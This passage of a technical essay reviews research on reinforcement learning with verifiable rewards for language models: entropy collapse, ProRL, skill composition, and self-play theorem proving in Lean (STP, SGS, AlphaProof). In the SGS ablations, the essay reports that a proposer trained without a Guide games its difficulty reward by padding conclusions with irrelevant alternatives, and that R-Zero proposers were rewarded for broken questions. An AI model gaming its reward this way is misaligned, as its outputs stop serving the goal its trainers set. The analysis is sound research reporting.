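
A plausible explanation for the formula is that a model that writes nearly the same solution 64 times gets the same reward each time, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes a similar mathematical result: low entropy limits how large a training update can be.

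A good fit doesn't prove that lost entropy causes the plateau, since a model that is learning the right answers should become more certain. Experiments that preserve entropy are better evidence. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes better test results when a stronger reward for uncertainty kept entropy from collapsing early. The *Recipe* page for Cui and colleagues' method in verl, a software library for reinforcement learning, reports that preserving entropy beat plain GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7B model and 6.4% with a 32B model.

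Entropy collapse seems to be one cause of the plateau, but not the only one. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling until its entropy matched the base model's. Its results at large k improved slightly but still trailed the base model's. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the link between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task, and that entropy is not a reliable guide to performance on most benchmarks. According to Chae and colleagues, Absolute Zero's entropy also collapsed, yet its losses at large k were smaller than is usual in RLVR.

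### ProRL's longer training

Perhaps most training runs stop too early, or collapse before they find anything new. NVIDIA tested this with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a training method designed to keep the model exploring in several ways. For example, it penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy but periodically replaces that copy with a recent version, so the penalty doesn't permanently tie the model to its starting point. NVIDIA argued that with enough of this training, a model could solve problems that its base model couldn't solve even when sampled many times.

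Wu and colleagues, four of whom also wrote the ProRL paper, confirmed that this happens. On three kinds of puzzle, a ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts they tried. But they also counted the questions that only the starting model solved. They gave each starting model and its trained version the same questions, usually with thousands of attempts, and recorded which model ever succeeded.

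| Trained model | Both solve it | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| OLMo-2, 1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model didn't, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. Some questions would be counted differently if the researchers repeated the sampling, because a model that very rarely solves a question may or may not do so in a given set of attempts. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't easily explain why losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

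About a tenth of the questions OLMo-2 solved after training were ones the starting model had not solved, compared with 2% for ProRL. But Wu and colleagues allowed only 256 attempts per question, so they would have missed more of the starting model's rare successes.

ProRL also complicates the entropy explanation. Its average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 during training, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The wording of each step became less predictable, but the model reached the same answer more often. Varied wording therefore doesn't guarantee that the model keeps trying different solutions.

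ProRL's starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which may have left it less to discover.

### New skills from old ones

The best case against a fixed ceiling comes from tasks where researchers control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, such as applying f and then g. The model learned combinations it had never seen and could also handle chains of more than two functions. The skill transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

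The model learned to combine functions only when the training problems required it. When Yuan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to single functions, the model got very good at them but couldn't combine them. They suspect that earlier pessimism about reinforcement learning came from testing it on tasks where the base model already did well if given many attempts, which left little room for improvement.

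Later experiments mostly support them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses the same kind of string task and reports that adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. After training on these joined problems, a 4B model solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary RLVR. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than they had practised with and solutions of an unfamiliar shape, although some shapes remained difficult.

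*OMEGA* (2025) is less encouraging. Reinforcement learning greatly improved individual mathematical skills, but the models often couldn't combine them. In one case, models trained to find greatest common divisors and polynomial roots made no progress on problems that required both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model then had to shrink a long string to a single letter in at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long to fit.

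The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a", which applies both rules in one step. The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they could rule out lucky guesses.

The model discovered shortcuts on easier problems, and these also worked on harder ones. Most of its training problems had solutions that fitted within the limit, and the base model could already solve half of the easiest test problems in 64 attempts. Shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations. Yue and colleagues stopped at 450 steps. The two counts aren't directly comparable, but a short run could easily miss a change that comes this late.

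Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone, as STaR and ReST-EM do, improved the model faster at first but then plateaued. If a correct solution contained an invalid step, fine-tuning trained the model to repeat that step. GRPO also trained on failed solutions, where invalid steps were more common, so it gradually discouraged them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, so the effect isn't confined to tiny models. But in both experiments the problems were hard mainly because of the length limit, and the base models might have solved some of them with a higher limit. Learning to compress a known procedure is a real gain, but it falls short of finding an idea that the model can't build from what it knows.

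### When do known skills combine?

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 23451 becomes 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. Qu also gave some versions of the models 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent, before and after the same reinforcement learning.

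| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 75.1 → 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 47.6 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 96.0 → 98.9 |

Without combined examples, all three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning, while Gemma went from 0% to 47.6%. Qu later checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning began, with 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts.

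Those few successes were apparently enough because every problem used the same two operations, so whatever Gemma learned from one string applied to all the others. The combined examples also gave the other two models some successes to build on, and their scores with 64 attempts then rose as well. With 300 examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 53% to 97%, so the training probably did more than make its existing solutions more reliable.

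## What happens when exact checking and fresh problems are both supplied?

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a theorem is a precise statement and a proof is a program. A proof compiles only if every step is correct, so a compiled proof shows that the statement follows from its premises. The compiler can check a proof without an answer key, even if nobody has proved the statement before.

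When a language model writes proofs in Lean, they are checked as exactly as AlphaZero's games are scored, and a second model can keep supplying new statements to prove. The second model is not an opponent, because it does well only when the first can make progress. Many of the models that write proofs produce the whole proof in one pass, without a tree search. Formal proof can therefore show how far a loop gets with only correct verdicts and fresh problems.

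The compiler also filters out most broken questions. In R-Zero, a question with a missing condition could earn the proposer the maximum reward. In Lean, nobody can prove a false statement, so every attempt fails and the proposer earns nothing. A theorem with contradictory premises still gets through, because anything follows from a contradiction and the compiler doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving. Proving such a theorem teaches the solver nothing.

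### STP and AlphaProof

Ordinary expert iteration plateaus quickly in formal proof because a model that fails on most theorems produces few correct proofs to learn from. *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) adds a proposer that writes new statements for the solver to prove. The proposer trains on those of its earlier statements that the solver could barely prove, so the statements get harder as the solver improves. The solver learns from its correct proofs by expert iteration.

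After generating 51.3 billion tokens in Lean, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook dataset. The previous best result from expert iteration was 13.1%. This is good evidence that new problems let the loop keep improving for longer, although the earlier result came from a different system, so the proposer may not account for the whole gain. The final model was still weak on hard problems. It proved only 8 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, a set based on a university competition, with 3,200 attempts at each.

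DeepMind's AlphaProof had far more problems to work with. It learned to find proofs by reinforcement learning on 80 million statements that had been automatically translated into formal language (Nature Asia, 2025). Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. This was equivalent to a silver medal, and it took several days of computation.

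AlphaProof also kept learning while it worked on a hard problem. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fixed copy of Gemini, Google's language model, wrote related problems for it to practise on. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) describes the training problems as "self-formulated", but translating a statement into Lean is different from inventing one. AlphaProof had a lot of outside material, and a medal doesn't show whether it was still improving when training stopped.

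### Two hundred rounds of self-play

Bailey and colleagues ran a similar loop for much longer, to find out whether it would stop improving. They chose 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, and tried to solve as many as possible. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), has three roles, all starting from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning in Lean. Besides a proposer and a solver, there is a Guide, which scores the proposer's problems and doesn't change during the loop. Each round works like this:

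1. For every target problem that the solver has never solved, the proposer writes one related but simpler problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it solved more than half the time.
4. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the Guide's score.

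Let s be the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed on a new problem. The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers:

difficulty = 1 − s, or 0 if s is zero or among the highest 30% in the batch

quality = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The Guide rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem has unnecessary premises and 0 if it doesn't. Quality can't fall below zero, and a complexity of 3 or 4 sets it to zero.

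Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of its eight attempts, and the Guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. Its difficulty is 0.75 and its quality is 6, so the reward is 4.5. If the solver proves another problem only once, but the Guide rates its convoluted conclusion 3 for complexity, the proposer gets no reward.

The main measure was the share of target problems that the solver had proved at least once. SGS overtook STP, which Bailey and colleagues ran on the same problems, after about a million attempts. It also passed the estimated limit of the best ordinary reinforcement learning run within 80 rounds. After 6.3 million attempts, it had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover could solve with four attempts each. (That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, since the small model had by then made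 more than a thousand attempts at each problem and trained on the ones that worked.)

Bailey and colleagues fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve as Khatri and colleagues. The estimated limit for SGS was 67.1%, which they report as 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning. When they refitted the SGS curve 100 times, each time to a random half of the data, the estimated limit had a standard deviation of 1.1%. This measures how sensitive the estimate is to individual data points, but not how much it would change if they repeated the experiment.

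### The problems that ordinary training never solved

The ordinary run left 1,346 of the 3,323 problems unsolved. SGS solved almost 10% of these (about 130) and made steady progress on them from the beginning. This is the best sign that the new problems helped the solver find proofs it would otherwise have missed.

However, the comparison favours SGS. The ordinary run scored zero on these problems because Bailey and colleagues selected the ones it had failed. A second ordinary run might have solved a few of them by chance. SGS also made 8 million attempts, compared with the ordinary run's 4 million, though many of the extra attempts went to the proposer's problems. The ordinary run had nearly stopped improving, so doubling its length probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

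The estimated limit of 67.1% is above the results so far. The ordinary run solved 1,977 problems, or 59.5%. Even if SGS solved all of those and another 130, its total would be about 63%. The estimate therefore depends on the curve continuing as predicted.

The score measures progress on the problems the solver was training on. It counts a problem as permanently solved after one correct proof, so it can't fall. The set of problems is fixed, so the score can't pass 100%, and the true maximum is probably lower because automatic translation into Lean sometimes produces false statements. Bailey and colleagues removed the statements that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove, but it may have missed some false ones.

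Within those restrictions, SGS raised the plateau but did not eliminate it. Its progress was slowing, and the best estimate is that about a third of the problems would remain unsolved no matter how long it ran.

### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues also ran versions of SGS with parts missing or replaced.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full method | Estimated limit of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Estimated limit of 65.5% |
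| Proposer never trained | Worse than having no Guide, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No target problems and no Guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| A different training method for the solver (CISPO) | No better than CISPO without a proposer |

The version without target problems is the most informative. Its proposer was asked in general terms for an interesting theorem and rewarded only for difficulty. It wrote plenty of problems that were new, exactly checkable and hard for the solver, but practising on them didn't help the solver with the targets. So fresh problems of the right difficulty, combined with exact checking, weren't enough.

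This version also lacks the Guide, so comparing it with the full method would mix the effects of two changes. The version without a Guide is a better comparison because it differs mainly in showing the proposer a target. That version did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning, so most of SGS's advantage came from aiming each new problem at something the solver couldn't yet do.

Removing the Guide lowered the estimated limit by 1.6 points, only slightly more than the 1.1% uncertainty in the fit, so the difference is weak evidence by itself. But the full method was ahead throughout training. After about 4 million attempts, the proposer without a Guide also began to write long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". Such conclusions rose from under 10% of problems to nearly all of them, and the average conclusion became almost ten times as long.

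A proposer can easily adjust a problem's difficulty by adding alternatives. To prove "A or B or C", the solver needs to prove only one of the three, so the proposer can hide a manageable claim among irrelevant ones. The solver must work out which part to prove, which makes the problem harder without making it more useful. This proposer produced more solvable problems than the full method did. The problems still got worse as training continued, even though they were valid and the proofs were correct. In R-Zero, by contrast, the questions had become invalid.

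With the Guide, the problems stayed about as short as the targets. For one target about side lengths, the proposer in round 195 wrote a related problem that assumed a particular order for the sides. A proof by cases has to make that assumption at some point, so the new problem was a sensible step towards the target. The proposer without a Guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives for the same target.

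In the version with an untrained proposer, the solver soon mastered most of what the fixed proposer could write, so the number of useful new problems fell and the loop became ordinary reinforcement learning again. The problems therefore need to improve along with the solver. AlphaProof's fixed copy of Gemini could have the same weakness in a long run, though it had to help with only one problem at a time.

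In the last version, the solver trained with CISPO, a method similar to GRPO, and its entropy collapsed, so its attempts lost variety. On most problems, its eight attempts either all succeeded or all failed, which left the proposer almost no reward to learn from. As a result, both the solver and the proposer stopped improving, even with Lean and the Guide still in place.

SGS relied on some outside help. Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after reviewing generated problems and identifying their flaws. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 answers from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its scores in the right format only 55% of the time. They expect a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, since what counts as a useful step will change as the solver improves.

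### When should the number of provable theorems grow?

STP and SGS depend on the solver being able to prove statements slightly beyond those it already knows. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyzes when this process could continue forever. It models mathematics as an infinite network in which every theorem is a point. Two theorems are linked only if no prover of the given type finds one much easier than the other.

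The loop starts with theorems whose proofs are known. In each round, it trains a prover until it is reliable on all but a small share ε of the current theorems. The proposer then moves from each theorem to a linked one, chosen at random in the simplest case. Linked theorems are about equally hard, so the prover should find a proof that the verifier accepts within a few attempts. The newly proved theorems become the training set for the next round.

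Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can handle grows exponentially if the network is well connected. In the simplest case, this means that there is some fixed number κ such that, for every finite group A of theorems,

κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

Here |∂A| is the number of links from the group to theorems outside it, and deg(A) is the total number of links its members have, counting a link twice if both ends are in the group. In other words, however large the group becomes, a fixed share of its links must still lead to theorems outside it.

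Suppose the theorems form a single line, each linked to the one before and the one after. Counting two links per theorem, a group of 1,000 consecutive theorems has 2,000 links, but only two lead out of the group. A group of a million still has only two, so the share of links leading out shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and the condition fails. The loop can keep finding theorems, but only at the ends of the line.

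Suppose instead that the network branches, with each theorem linking to three others and the branches never rejoining. A connected group of n theorems then has n + 2 links leading out, from a total of 3n. This is always more than a third, so the condition holds with κ = 3, and the number of new theorems within reach grows with the group.

The guaranteed size after t rounds is a constant multiplied by

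[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

With κ = 3, the formula guarantees growth only if ε, the prover's failure rate on its training theorems, is below 1/18, or about 5.6%. At a 1% failure rate, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% per round and doubles every seven or eight rounds.

This is compounding in the strict sense, but the proof relies on assumptions that may not hold in practice. The loop must list the theorems linked to any given theorem, whereas SGS needed a trained proposer and a Guide to find useful ones. Chen and Li also assume that training can always produce a reliable prover for the current theorems if their proofs are known. Training would presumably fail to do this eventually for a network of fixed size, as it did for the smaller networks in Connect Four. The theorem therefore shows what follows if the model itself has no ceiling, but it isn't evidence that real models have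 none.

A prover can also prove more theorems without proving deeper ones. If it can add three-digit numbers, it can prove a huge number of theorems such as 214 + 530 = 744, and even more with four digits, without learning any new mathematics. The alternatives in SGS could multiply in the same way, since a proof of A also proves "A or B" for any B. Chen and Li point out that STP needed hand-made filters to remove inelegant statements.

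Chen and Li suggest measuring the diversity of a prover's knowledge by counting the theorems within a few links of something it already knows. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems. If the first prover's six are close together, they share most of their neighbours. If the second prover's six are spread over two areas, they have many more neighbours in total. The second prover's knowledge is more diverse because it could reduce a wider range of problems to ones it can solve. Chen and Li also design a proposer that favours new theorems with more varied neighbours. However, their measure captures breadth rather than depth, since a theorem can have many neighbours without being deep.

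### Longer sums

For some tasks, a short program can write harder problems, so the loop doesn't need a trained proposer. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used such a program to extend the kind of addition loop that Zelikman and colleagues had tried with STaR. They first trained a very small transformer, with 14 million parameters, on two million sums of up to 16 digits with correct answers. In each later round, the program wrote 50,000 sums one digit longer, and the model answered them and trained on its own answers.

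The model wrote its digits in reverse, starting with the units. This makes addition easier, because each carry affects the digit that comes next. Its answers were never checked, but after more than 80 rounds the model was still almost perfect on numbers of up to 100 digits. Harder tasks needed some filtering.

| Task | Correct answers supplied for | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | Up to 16 digits | None | Nearly perfect to 100 digits |
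| Copying digits | Up to 10 digits | None | Perfect past 120 digits after about 100 rounds |
| Ordinary addition | Up to 10 digits | Length of answer | Over 98% correct to 70 digits after 60 rounds |
| Multiplication | Up to 5 × 5 digits | Length and agreement between models | Nearly perfect to 9 × 9 digits after 31 rounds |
| Shortest path in a maze | Up to 9 steps | Agreement between models | Successful up to 30 steps |

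Without a filter, ordinary addition began to fail after a few rounds. A few wrong answers at one length caused more at the next, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Most of the wrong answers were too short, so the researchers could remove many of them by comparing each answer's length with the longest in the batch. For multiplication, they trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct.

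On the mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checked every move, which counts against the idea that a long-running loop always needs an exact verifier. Majority voting had collapsed in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, but there all the votes came from a single model. Lee and colleagues' models trained separately, so they were less likely to make the same mistake. They also kept training on the original correct answers and moved to harder problems each round, so giving the same answer to every problem would not have been rewarded for long.

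The gains did compound in addition and copying. As training continued, the model could solve problems that exceeded the longest it had seen by a growing margin. Lee and colleagues could therefore add several lengths per round instead of one, and the maximum length rose faster and faster. For multiplication, this cut the number of rounds needed to reach 10 × 10 digits from 41 to 19. However, the faster schedule relied on the true answers, which the researchers used to decide how much to increase the length in each round.

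A 100-digit sum uses the same method as a 16-digit one, repeated more times, so each increase in length was a small step. When Lee and colleagues tried multiplication without written working, the model couldn't solve even slightly longer problems, so the loop couldn't start. They also note that most mathematics and language tasks have no agreed measure of difficulty, so a program can't simply make the next problem one step harder.

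### Four hundred problem generators

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried to bring such a supply of problems to general reasoning. They wrote 400 programs by hand, each of which generates one kind of problem, such as sorting, Sudoku or calculus, at any level of difficulty and checks the answers. A program doesn't always have to solve the problems it generates. For example, it can create an integration problem by differentiating a function and giving the model the result to integrate.

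Each program starts at its easiest level. When the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the top level, the program adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest one. Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed difficulty ranges, using Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting and multiplication. With an easy fixed range, the model mastered every problem and stopped learning, even though the program could still write endless new examples. With a wide fixed range, the model kept training but wasted more effort on problems that were too easy or too hard. Adjusting the difficulty kept the largest share of problems useful.

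More kinds of problem also helped. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the programs, then tested them on 50 that none had seen. Every model did better when trained on more programs. A single program can supply unlimited problems, so the benefit came from variety. This fits the SGS result, where a large number of new theorems helped only if they were relevant to something else the solver needed to do.

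They then used all 400 programs to further train the second version of ProRL, a model that had already plateaued after over 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. The table shows what further training added to its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic.

| Further training | GPU-hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |
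| The 400 adjustable programs | About 1,100 | 3.37 points |

This is strong evidence that the model's earlier plateau was partly due to the problems it was trained on. Both runs started from the same weights, so the base model can't explain the difference. Wu and colleagues had found that this version of ProRL lost more solvable problems than it gained, but it could evidently still improve with different practice. But the gain is modest, and 1,100 GPU-hours is only about a twentieth of the model's earlier training, so the result doesn't show whether the new programs would have led to another plateau.

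At least one of the programs also never got past its easiest level. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model on 256 of them together, the highest level it had reached on each program after 400 steps ranged from 0, the easiest, to 12. Adjustable difficulty helps only if the model can learn to solve the easiest problems.

People still had to decide what kinds of problem the model should practise. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write the programs, but the instructions were sometimes ambiguous, the problems weren't reliably valid or varied, and the checks could fail on unusual answers. The models also struggled to design problems that are easy to check but hard to solve, so the researchers wrote all 400 programs themselves.
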